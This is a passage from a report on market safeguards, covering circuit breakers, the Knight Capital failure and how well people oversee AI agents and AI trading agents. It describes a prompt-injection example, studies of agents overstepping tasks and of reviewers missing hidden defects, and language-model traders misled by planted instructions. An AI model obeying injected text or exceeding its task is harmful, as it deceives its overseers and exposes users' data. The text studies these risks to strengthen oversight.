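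A spokesman for the regulator blamed a magnet effect, in which traders who expect a halt rush to sell before it starts and so trigger it. China's design encouraged this because a further fall of only two percentage points after the first halt would close the market for the day, giving anyone who needed cash good reason to sell immediately. But investors had other reasons to sell that week, including a falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders.

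Something similar had happened in the United States on 27 October 1997, when the market reopened at 3:06 p.m. after its first halt and reached the second threshold, less than three percentage points lower, in 24 minutes. The industry came to believe that the narrow gap between the thresholds and the prospect of an early close might have added to the selling. Today the first two US thresholds are six percentage points apart, and only the third closes the market for the day.

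The economists Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov, Jiang Wang and Hao Xing show in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* that a magnet effect does not require panic. Their model has two groups of investors, and the more optimistic group borrows to buy more shares. While the market is open, these investors can manage their debt by selling gradually as prices fall and repaying what they owe. During a halt they cannot sell, and a further fall could wipe them out.

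They therefore have to cut their borrowing before the halt begins. The only buyers are the pessimists, who will take the extra shares only at a lower price. Everyone expects this, so prices fall and become more volatile as the market nears the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers compared the same market with and without a breaker and found that the breaker generally lowered prices.

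How much this matters in practice depends on how long investors expect to be unable to trade. In the basic version of the model, the market stays closed for the rest of the day, which is much closer to China's 7% rule or the 20% rule in the United States than to a 15-minute halt. The model also leaves out some of the reasons for having a breaker. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy points out that models in which some traders know more than others tend to produce more favorable results for circuit breakers, since a halt gives traders time to learn what others know.

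Random price movements can also look like a magnet effect. Suppose an index has already fallen 6% and moves randomly in small steps, with up and down equally likely. It has a two-in-three chance of reaching a 7% loss before recovering to a 4% loss, because 7% is closer. To establish that a breaker attracts prices, researchers have to show that prices reach the threshold more often, or faster, than they would have without it.

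### The four halts of March 2020

The market-wide circuit breaker first halted trading under its new thresholds during the Covid-19 pandemic, when it did so four times in eight trading days, each time at the 7% threshold. The table shows the S&P 500's falls from the previous close, as reported by the MWCB Working Group.

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
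| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The working group, made up of exchanges and FINRA with advisers from large trading and investment firms, concluded that the halts had worked as intended and seemed to have calmed the market without causing harm. All S&P 500 stocks reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Second-to-second price swings were also smaller after trading resumed.

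There is strong evidence that the halts worked mechanically, but weaker evidence that they calmed the market. Three of the four came within six minutes of the opening, which is usually the most volatile part of the day. Prices would probably have settled somewhat without a halt, and researchers cannot observe by how much.

The working group also found no sign of a magnet effect at 7% or 13%. On 11 March the index fell 6.07% and then recovered some of the loss. On the four halt days it kept falling after trading resumed, which suggests that the 7% threshold had not been drawing prices toward it. On 16 March it came within a percentage point of the second threshold but did not reach it. One member had served on a committee that wanted to raise the first threshold to 10% in 2016, partly because of events in China, but now agreed that this was unnecessary.

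Most of this evidence is a weak test of whether traders rush to sell before a halt. On 16 March the market was open for only one second before the halt, which left almost no time to sell. On 9 and 12 March the bad news had arrived overnight, and futures had already hit their own limit before shares opened. On 18 March the market fell gradually towards the threshold over about two hours, which makes it the best test of the four, but a single case is limited evidence.

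Other researchers disagree about what happened just before the halts. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices seemed to fall faster as they neared the threshold. The World Federation of Exchanges used detailed trading records and found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before a halt. Its data are better suited to the question, but it is a trade body whose members run the halts, so it has an interest in the answer. A strong magnet effect at 7% seems unlikely in the US market. There is no evidence either way at the 20% threshold, which would close the market for the day.

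The halt reached futures trading about a minute late. A computer checked the index every second, and the exchanges promptly halted more than 9,000 shares and funds. But CME, where the E-Mini trades, did not receive the data feed that carried the signal. Its staff waited for someone from the NYSE to announce the halt on a conference call and then halted trading manually. About 4,400 contracts traded in the meantime.

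A minute's delay did little harm in March 2020 because the NYSE had opened the phone call before each halt, when everyone could see that one was likely. If the market had collapsed without warning, staff would first have had to get the right people on the phone, and the steepest part of the 2010 flash crash lasted only four and a half minutes.

Following recommendations from an earlier task force, CME widened its overnight limit from 5% to 7% in October 2020 to match the first threshold for shares. It also agreed to reopen futures ten minutes into a 15-minute halt, so share traders would have a price to go by when their market reopened.

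### A market with no common halt

Crypto exchanges trade day and night and have no shared circuit breaker. Many let customers borrow heavily. A customer with $10 of her own money might hold $100 worth of bitcoin, so a 10% fall would wipe out her money. The exchange's software automatically sells her position before that happens, without waiting for her to add more money. This is called liquidation. The sale can push the price down far enough to force the liquidation of another customer's position, much as one stop-loss order can trigger another.

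On 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and crypto prices plunged. CoinGlass, a data company, counted about $19 billion of liquidations in 24 hours, affecting more than 1.6 million traders. It warned that the true total was probably higher, because some exchanges do not report every liquidation. On Binance, the largest exchange, a token called USDe that is meant to be worth a dollar fell to about 65 cents, while it stayed much closer to a dollar elsewhere. Customers who had used USDe as security for loans could lose their positions because of a price found only on Binance. Binance later paid about $283 million in compensation.

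These figures come from a data company and an exchange, and are less reliable than those for the flash crash, when two regulators could demand records from everyone involved. The figures still suggest that automatic selling made the fall worse. The difference between USDe's price on Binance and elsewhere also resembles what happened to US funds in August 2015, when arbitrageurs failed to keep prices in line as they normally do.

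A circuit breaker might have helped, but only if all the main exchanges had used it. If one exchange stops trading while the others continue, its customers can't sell there or add to their positions, and prices keep falling elsewhere. When it reopens, it has to liquidate all those positions at once. Chen and his colleagues' argument also applies especially to a market with so much borrowing, because customers who expected a halt would have a strong reason to leave the market before it happened. Limits on borrowing would address the problem more directly.

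### Making speed worth less

Trading halts occasionally interrupt the race between fast traders but don't change it. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim propose removing most of the reward for winning it. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), they attribute the race to the basic design of modern exchanges, which handle orders one at a time in the order they arrive.

Suppose the E-Mini rises, so a fund tracking the same index should cost a little more. A market maker who has offered to sell the fund at the old price tries to cancel her offer, while nine other firms try to buy from her before she can. All ten saw the same public news and are equally fast, but she has to beat all nine others, so she loses the race nine times out of ten. She charges everyone slightly more to cover the resulting losses.

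Competition between the firms doesn't remove this cost. Budish and his colleagues compared the E-Mini with the largest fund that tracks the S&P 500 and found that the typical opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 but only 7 in 2011. Although firms had spent a great deal on speed, the profit from each opportunity barely changed, and it still went to whoever was fastest.

The proposed remedy is a frequent batch auction, in which the exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then carries out all the trades at a single price. A speed advantage of a tenth of a millisecond then matters only if news arrives in the last thousandth of the interval. If it arrives earlier, every firm sees it before the auction closes, and the firm offering the best price gets the trade.

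Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill later measured the races in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022). Ordinary market data show only the winner of a race, so they obtained every message that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange over about two months in 2015, including attempts that failed because another trader was faster. A typical share in the FTSE 100, an index of large UK companies, had roughly one race a minute. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, although the average was around 80 millionths. They accounted for about a fifth of all trading, and six firms won more than 80% of them.

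Each race was worth only about £2. Spread over all trading, the cost was 0.0042%, or 42 pence on a £10,000 trade. The researchers estimate that eliminating this cost would make trading about 17% cheaper for investors, and that it totals about $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide. The London figures are convincing because they include the traders who lost the races, but the worldwide estimate assumes that other markets resemble London. Budish, one of the researchers, had also been arguing for batch auctions for years.

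Some exchanges have tried a simpler idea, the speed bump. IEX, a US exchange, sends orders through a coil of cable that delays them by 350 millionths of a second. The delay helps because it doesn't apply to IEX itself, which can update the prices of certain waiting orders before a fast trader's order arrives. Delaying everyone equally wouldn't change who acts first.

Neither approach gives people time to think. An auction every tenth of a second is still too fast for a person to follow, and a large seller could push the price down over a series of auctions, much as the fund company's selling pushed it down on 6 May 2010. Batch auctions could plausibly make market makers somewhat more willing to keep trading when prices fall, because faster rivals could no longer trade against their outdated quotes. Even so, trading would still have to be halted in a crash.

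### Trading through the night

Both US mechanisms are designed for a trading day from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. Nasdaq, NYSE Arca and three other exchanges plan to add an overnight session from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. New York time, starting on 6 December 2026, according to CNA's *Wall Street's 23-hour trading day opens new opportunities for Asian investors*. Together with the sessions before and after normal hours, this would keep the market open 23 hours a day, five days a week.

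Some private trading venues already operate overnight. They handled only 0.9% of US trading in August 2026, but their daily volume had more than quadrupled in a year, according to UA.News' *US exchanges launch 23-hour stock trading from December 6*. A single large order can move the price further overnight because fewer people are trading.

The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets temporary rules for overnight trading. The overnight price limits are much wider than the daytime ones and do not move. Usually, the lower limit is 20% below the lower of the day's closing price and the last price as of 7:45 p.m., and the upper limit is 20% above the higher of the two. If a share closed at $25 and last traded at $24, it could trade between $19.20 and $30. The daytime range for a large company's share at $25 is $23.75 to $26.25.

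Trading does not pause automatically when a share reaches a night limit, but the exchange that lists the share can halt trading until the night session ends if it thinks this necessary. A person therefore has to make a decision that software makes during the day, at hours when fewer people are likely to be watching. However, Nasdaq and NYSE Arca will refuse market orders overnight, which removes one of the causes of the extreme prices in 2010 and 2015.

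The exchanges proposed these rules on 27 May 2026 and the SEC approved them 70 days later. Unlike most earlier safeguards of this kind, they should be in place before overnight trading begins on the exchanges. The exchanges intend to study the first months of that trading and then propose permanent rules.

Two gaps remain. The night limits end at 4 a.m., and the daytime limits do not begin until 9:30. The exchanges left this gap deliberately, because companies often publish their results in the early morning and prices may need to move a long way. The second gap is that the market-wide halt does not apply at night. *Market-wide circuit breakers*, by the trading firm Optiver, argues that coordination between shares and futures should extend to the hours before the opening.

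The second gap could matter if prices fell sharply overnight. The E-Mini's overnight limit, which CME set at 7% in 2020, is much tighter than the 20% limit for shares. If futures fell by 7%, a fund that wanted to hedge could not sell them below that limit, but it could still sell shares, in a market with few buyers. In March 2020 futures reached their overnight limit, then 5%, before three of the four halts. Investors could not yet trade shares on exchanges through the night, so much of the selling had to wait until morning.

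## Knight Capital in 2012 and the duty to supervise automated systems

An exchange-level halt comes after prices have moved, but a trading firm can stop its own faulty orders before they reach the market. US rules already required firms to have controls for this when Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012.

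Knight's staff noticed almost at once that something was wrong, but they had no automatic limit to stop the orders and no instructions on when to disconnect. Many companies now supervise AI agents in a similar way, with a person who watches and can intervene. Recent experiments suggest that these people miss many harmful actions.

### The eighth server

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case, traces the failure back to 2003. That year Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left it inside SMARS, the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Power Peg counted the shares it had traded so that it would stop once it had filled the order. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to another part of the program and did not check whether Power Peg still worked without it.

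In July 2012 Knight updated SMARS to handle a new NYSE programme for small investors' orders. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the code to seven servers and missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

When the programme started on 1 August, seven servers handled the orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused setting switched on Power Peg, which no longer stopped when an order had been filled. The faulty code processed 212 customer orders that morning and made 4 million trades, about 19,000 per order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

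From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent Knight staff 97 e-mails that identified an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Staff had almost an hour and a half before the market opened at 9:30, which was probably enough time to find the missing code. So although the speed of trading explains why the loss grew so large, it doesn't explain why nobody prevented it.

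Staff then tried to fix the problem while SMARS was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, since going back to the previous version is usually sensible when new software misbehaves. But the fault was in the old Power Peg code, which then started running on those servers too.

### What a five-minute response would have saved

A loss of $460 million in 45 minutes is about $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. If the loss grew at a constant rate, stopping SMARS after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million and saved about $409 million. With Knight's first estimate of $440 million, the saving would have been about $391 million.

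The loss per minute probably rose, because the failed repair spread the problem to more servers. Large positions also tend to cost more per share to sell off than small ones. The estimate of the saving is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

### The Market Access Rule

The SEC had adopted the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) in November 2010. In *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, which introduced the rule, the agency was particularly concerned about brokers who let customers send orders straight to an exchange without any checks. By one estimate, such orders made up 38% of daily share trading.

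The same document gives an example similar to Knight's failure. A faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The SEC concluded that controls had to apply before an order reached the exchange.

The rule requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to block orders that would take the firm or a customer past a preset financial limit, and orders that look like mistakes because of their price, size or repetition. Brokers must also describe these controls in writing and review them at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule. Firms had to comply from 14 July 2011, or from 30 November for some requirements, so the whole rule had applied for eight months when Knight's software failed.

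Most of Knight's controls checked orders before they reached SMARS. Knight had no adequate check on the orders SMARS sent out, such as comparing them with the orders that went in. A cap kept the price of each order within 9.5% of the market price, but it did not cover the 212 orders, which Knight had received before the opening. The cap would have missed most of the problem anyway, because most of the orders looked normal individually and there were just far too many of them.

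The unwanted shares collected in an account with a limit of $2 million. On average, Knight's positions grew by about $2.5 million a second, so the account probably passed its limit within about a second. The software kept sending orders because Knight had not connected it to the limit. One of Knight's trading groups already had a system that automatically shut down some strategies when losses passed a limit, so the firm knew how to build one.

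To monitor the firm as a whole, Knight relied on people watching a tool called PMON. It showed positions only after the trades had happened, gave no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure and did not display the limits, so staff had to remember them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff still noticed the growing position at the opening, but the account held shares from several sources and they could not quickly tell where the shares came from. Knight therefore spent most of the 45 minutes finding the cause and trying to repair it, while SMARS was still connected to the market.

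The human checks required by the rule had also failed. In 2011, Knight's compliance staff concluded that the firm met the requirements after an assessment that largely listed existing controls and confirmed they worked as intended. The assessment did not cover what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight repaired that system without looking for similar weaknesses elsewhere. In March 2012, its chief executive signed a certificate stating only that the firm had "processes" to comply, a drafting error he did not notice.

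Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight settled 441 days after the failure without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them. The payment was less than 3% of the trading loss, and other firms probably learned more from the loss than from the penalty.

### Pre-trade limits and kill switches

A pre-trade limit works even if nobody has noticed or understood the problem. If Knight's $2 million limit had blocked further orders, the loss would have been about $140,000 at the average rate. With a kill switch, staff can stop the program and cancel its waiting orders before looking for the fault.

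The EU's rules for algorithmic traders are more specific than the Market Access Rule. Delegated Regulation 2017/589, known as RTS 6, has applied since January 2018. It requires firms to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately, on every venue where they trade. They must also limit the price, value and volume of orders and the number of messages they send. Another required control, well suited to Knight's problem, disables a trading system after it has repeated a strategy a set number of times, until a designated staff member turns it back on.

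RTS 6 also requires people to monitor trading in real time, with automatic alerts within five seconds of a problem. Knight lost about $850,000 in an average five seconds, which it could easily have survived. A person can't diagnose much in five seconds, so the alert helps only if whoever receives it can stop the program without first finding the cause.

These controls have drawbacks. A limit low enough to catch every error will also block legitimate orders on a busy day. A kill switch is hard to use because it blocks legitimate orders too. SMARS handled at least 1% of all US share trading, so stopping it would have left customers with unfilled orders, and an employee unsure of the cause would have had good reason to hesitate. Automatic stops can also harm others, as they probably did when many firms' systems paused together in the 2010 flash crash.

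### Article 14 and the duty of human oversight

The EU AI Act relies more on people. Article 14 requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limitations, ignore or override its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations.

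For most high-risk systems, nobody has to approve each decision. The main exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for many systems on 2 August 2026, but a law postponing it entered into force six days earlier. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates for high-risk systems are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety checks. The list does not include ordinary trading programs or coding agents.

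Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch or how fast, so the protection it gives will depend heavily on how well people can oversee automated systems.

### How well people check AI agents

The usual safeguard for AI agents is a prompt for the user to approve the next action. Like checking Knight's orders one at a time, this can miss a harmful sequence of actions that each look fine. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices, but instructions hidden in a document lead the agent to copy the full invoices into a report. The prompt to approve sending the report shows the correct recipient, and nothing in it looks wrong.

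Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested 80 volunteers on such cases. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four displays. Volunteers who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests and took a median of 16 seconds per decision. Those who saw the user's original instructions and an explanation of how earlier steps led to the request approved 24% and took 33 seconds. This second group also approved slightly fewer of the safe requests, 86% compared with 92% for the ordinary prompt.

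Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. A plain log of the same facts reduced unsafe approvals to 32.5%, and the further gain from organising those facts could be due to chance. The study was exploratory, and half the requests were unsafe, probably a far higher share than most users see in practice. People who rarely see a harmful request may well check less carefully.

Even the faster of these reviewers could not have supervised Knight's orders. At 16 seconds per trade, checking all 4 million within 45 minutes would have taken about 24,000 people.

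Some approvals that look like errors may reflect what the user wants. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people who did not work in software to supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. People who had to approve every action let through 40% of these seven. Of these people, 88% approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, but only 35% let the agent read private messages.

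Yan also tested whether people did better if they set rules in advance. For each of four types of action, such as spending money, participants could choose to allow it, forbid it or be asked each time. They chose to be asked in 114 of 140 cases, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The rules group blocked fewer unrequested actions than the group that decided on every action individually. Yan added some participants to the rules group without random assignment, so the comparison is less reliable than a fully randomised one.

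People can also feel sure of their checking when it has failed. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the available tests did not reveal. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 such defects, although the researchers had told them the tests covered only basic functions. When they missed one, they usually rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

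A visible failure may make people more careful only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent had visibly failed in the previous task, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and overall detection was about the same before and after a visible failure. Participants' detection rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after they saw their results, so feedback or practice may help.

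Evidence from ordinary work suggests that habit makes reviewers more lenient towards AI agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Reviewers approved 28% of submissions in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42% in the latest tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over the period. The study did not measure code quality, so the agents may simply have improved, but that would not by itself explain why approval of human work fell.

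The AI company Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the loss of attention "approval fatigue". The 97% alone is weak evidence of inattention, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of prompts if only one in a hundred were harmful. A test of dangerous commands is more informative. Hyrax, a software vendor that described Anthropic's results, reports that people blocked 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%), with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, and that an automated classifier blocked 89%.

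Anthropic made this automated review the default on several of its plans in August 2026. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that automated review matched or beat manual review on every measure Anthropic tested. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that result, because agents that stop less often get more work done. Even so, the difference is large enough that frequent prompts are unlikely to be a strong safeguard.

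Some users have already stopped reading approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with how agents handled files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking permission, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompts did not make clear what the command would do to the files.

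### The case for keeping people involved

Human review can be worth paying for even if it catches few destructive requests. Suppose an agent asks for 1,000 approvals a month, and one of them would destroy records worth $50,000. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of destructive requests saves $6,800 a month on average, for about four and a half hours of work at 16 seconds per request. If a classifier has already stopped 89% of the destructive requests, the same work saves only about $750, assuming the ones it missed are no harder for the reviewer to spot.

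How much a person adds to an automated check depends on whether both miss the same things. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of a person who catches 80% of hazards and an AI that catches 60%. If their errors are independent, both miss only 8% of hazards. With the rates from Anthropic's test, a person would reduce the share missed from 11% to about 9.5%. The gain would be larger if the person tended to notice what the classifier missed.

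People sometimes notice what machines cannot. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a handful of missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more. Experiments on routine approvals can't measure the value of such a decision. But famous successes are a biased sample, and Petrov had minutes to think, whereas Knight's staff would have had to stop the orders before they could use that time.

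Users also know what they want, which is information an agent lacks. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies with 12 people each and found that participants' ideas of a correct answer often changed as the work went on. They argue that user review will therefore remain important even as agents improve. Their redesigned display helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and it made them more confident when they missed an error.

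This suggests asking people about goals and plans more often than about single commands. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with about 3% of individual prompts. Users may reject a plan for reasons other than danger, but the difference suggests that people exercise judgement when the question is worth their attention.

Accountability is a separate reason to keep people involved. If a named person is responsible for a system, regulators have someone to question and the firm has more reason to invest in controls. But that person needs real power over the system. It would be unfair to blame a reviewer who had 16 seconds and saw only the last step. The SEC brought its case against Knight rather than against the technician who missed a server, which put responsibility on the party that could have paid for better controls.

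Firms can test whether their reviewers provide real protection. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends giving reviewers planted proposals with serious errors and having the system block those actions even if someone approves them. If reviewers do approve them, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the firm's policy states. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests a simpler check of whether review times stay the same as the agent's work becomes more complex. At Knight, a drill simulating a breach of the $2 million limit might well have revealed that PMON would give no alert and that nobody knew when to disconnect.

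## AI agents as traders: experiments and the proposed market-wide stop

Knight's loss came from one firm's faulty program, and limits inside that firm could have contained it. Such limits would help much less if AI agents at many firms each placed orders of a sensible size but all sold at once. Regulators have begun to ask whether markets need a separate stop for that case, although few AI agents seem to trade on their own yet.

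### How far agents trade today

In her 30 June speech *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026) said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. Her evidence was a review of what practitioners say about their use of AI, which may be incomplete because a firm with a profitable trading agent has good reason not to advertise it.

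Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned of similar dangers on 16 November 2026. According to CNA, he said that greater reliance on AI models in trading could lead to herd-like behaviour and that self-learning algorithms could manipulate markets. The Fed had just published a survey in which 87% of its contacts named AI as a risk to the financial system, but the worries CNA lists from the survey are cyberattacks, AI-related financing and a fall in share prices, not trading agents.

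AI can also influence trading without placing any orders. Tobias Adrian (2026) said in a speech, *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*, that generative AI may speed up the writing and testing of trading strategies. Ordinary programs can then carry out these strategies. If many firms ask the same model for ideas, their programs could trade alike even though a person approved each one.

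### Why acting alike matters more than acting fast

Suppose that 1,000 agents each have a 10% chance of selling in any given minute. On average 100 of them sell. How far the number strays from 100 depends on whether they decide independently:

Variance of the number of sellers = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)r]

Here n is the number of agents, p is each agent's chance of selling, and r is the correlation between any two agents' decisions. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, and is roughly the typical distance from the average. Each agent alone contributes p(1 − p) to the variance, for a total of np(1 − p). Each agent also forms a pair with each of the other n − 1 agents, and each pairing adds another rp(1 − p). With 999 pairings per agent, even a small r makes the pairings account for most of the variance.

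If r is 0, the standard deviation is about 9.5 sellers. If r is 0.1, it is about 95.

A correlation of 0.1 is easy to overlook when comparing two agents, but its effect is clear among 1,000. If one agent sells, the chance that another sells in the same minute rises from 10% to 19%. Among 1,000 agents, this correlation can arise when about 68 sell in nine minutes out of ten and about 385 sell in the tenth, which keeps the average at about 100 a minute. If buyers can absorb 150 sales a minute, independent agents would practically never overwhelm them, but these agents would do so about once every ten minutes.

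Speed matters too, because it determines how long new buyers have to arrive. When fast agents decide independently, however, their purchases and sales mostly offset each other. Slowing the correlated agents would give buyers more time, but the market would still have to absorb 385 sales. Adding more agents would not help much either, as with the households whose shopping assistants shared a model.

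The formula treats all agents as equally large and r as fixed. In a real market, r probably rises during a crisis, when everyone is watching the same news.

### Do AI agents follow the crowd?

Fed governor Lisa Cook (2025) said in her speech *A Policymaker’s View Of Financial Stability* that generative AI in trading could both increase and decrease financial stability. Experiments so far give some support to both possibilities.

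The most encouraging experiment comes from two economists in the Federal Reserve system. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a published experiment with language models in place of the original participants, 32 finance professionals in London. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic, Llama 3 70B from Meta and Nova Pro from Amazon.

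The traders in this experiment trade an asset that is worth either 0 or 100. Each trader gets a private hint, which is right 70% of the time, and sees what earlier traders did. The price rises after a purchase and falls after a sale. Herding here means ignoring one's own hint and copying the majority.

In the first version of the game, the price fully reflects earlier trades, so traders do best by following their own hints. The models did so in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. In the second version, the figures were 97% and 51%, and the models never herded.

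In the second version, however, herding is sometimes profitable. The price-setter doubts that there is any news about the asset and so barely moves the price, while traders who receive a hint know that there is news. After two purchases, the price is only about 58, but a trader with a bad hint should still value the asset at about 69 and buy it, because the purchases suggest that others had good hints. Copying the majority was the best choice in just over a third of the models' decisions, but the models never did so in those cases.

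The models' explanations suggest that they resisted following the crowd largely because they ignored the information in other traders' decisions. In nearly two thirds of the explanations, the model valued the asset from its own hint alone, at 70 after a good hint or 30 after a bad one. One agent with a bad hint bought at 15.52 because that was less than 30, although the last four traders had all sold.

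A firm that wanted higher profits would try to correct this. To test what might happen, Hansen and Lee told the models in each round whether herding was the best choice. In the second version of the game, the models then herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. Low herding is therefore not a fixed property of AI traders, and firms have a clear incentive to remove it.

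Another variation changed only the colours of the hints, from white for good and blue for bad to red for good and green for bad. The models then bought on bad hints and sold on good ones in a quarter of all decisions. Claude 3.5 got every decision wrong, while Claude 3.7 performed about as well as before. Newer models may well avoid this mistake, but in a market where everyone used Claude 3.5, all the traders would have been wrong at once.

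### Acting alike without copying

Agents can also behave alike without watching each other, because they respond to the same information in the same way. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) looked for this by giving seven language models 64 invented market scenarios, which varied the asset's price relative to its true value, recent price trends and analysts' views. For each model, they removed the part of its trades explained by the gap between price and true value, then compared what was left across all 21 pairs of models.

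The remaining parts were more alike in pairs of models that scored higher on general capability tests. It made no significant difference whether the same company had made both models. If this is right, regulators could do little to reduce correlated behaviour by encouraging firms to buy from different AI companies.

That conclusion needs more evidence. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so one unusual model could affect six of them. Only three pairs seem to share a maker, which is too few to rule out an effect. The remaining parts aren't necessarily mistakes either, since two models that both respond sensibly to an analyst's report would count as correlated.

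Ross and colleagues estimate that pooling any number of these models would still leave about half of a single model's variance, which implies an average correlation of almost 0.5. This figure can't go directly into the formula above, because it describes part of the size of a trade rather than the decision to sell. It is probably also too high, because the researchers averaged five answers per scenario, which removed some random variation. Still, it suggests that a correlation of 0.1 between trading agents is plausible.

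The researchers then simulated a market for one asset over 100 rounds. Its true value started at 100, jumped to 120 and later dropped to 90. Some traders bought and sold at random, and the researchers gradually replaced them with copies of one language model: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. The more agents there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value. Once agents had replaced all the random traders, the average gap was between 1.3 and 2.1 points, depending on the model. The agents acted alike, which helped keep the price accurate because their information was good.

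In a further test, every agent received eight comments each round claiming that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high and telling it to trade on a lower estimate. When the true value jumped to 120 with the price still near 100, an agent that cut the displayed value by 25% arrived at 90 and sold. With only AI agents in the market, the average gap between price and true value was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. When the comments were neutral, every order pushed the price in the right direction. With the false comments, the share fell to 68% for the Gemini agents, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet.

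The test was severe because the comments were false, unanimous and present in every round. They also included an instruction, so the result partly measures how readily the models follow instructions. People who heard nothing else might have sold too, but the study had no human traders for comparison. The market simulations also used too few models to establish that more capable ones do more harm. Sonnet had the highest capability scores and the worst accuracy under false comments, yet the comments added less to price swings in its market than in the other two.

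The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Hansen and Lee gave each agent its own hint, so the same reasoning often led to different trades, whereas Ross and colleagues' agents all read the same comments and reasoned their way to the same trades. Real trading agents would share much of their news, so Ross and colleagues' set-up is more realistic in that respect. But firms would also give their agents different data, instructions and risk limits, and nobody knows how much variety this would add.

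### Learning to hold back

AI traders could also harm a market without causing a crash. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated traders that had private information and learned by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. These programs, which were not language models, learned to earn more than they would have in a competitive market, without agreement, communication or intent.

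Suppose two traders both know that a share priced at $100 is really worth $110. Every share they buy raises the price by 5 cents, and both pay the final price. If each buys 70 shares, the price rises to $107 and each gains $210. If each buys only 50, the price rises to $105 and each gains $250. Both gain more by holding back, but a trader who cheats by buying 70 while the other buys 50 gains $280 and leaves the other with $200.

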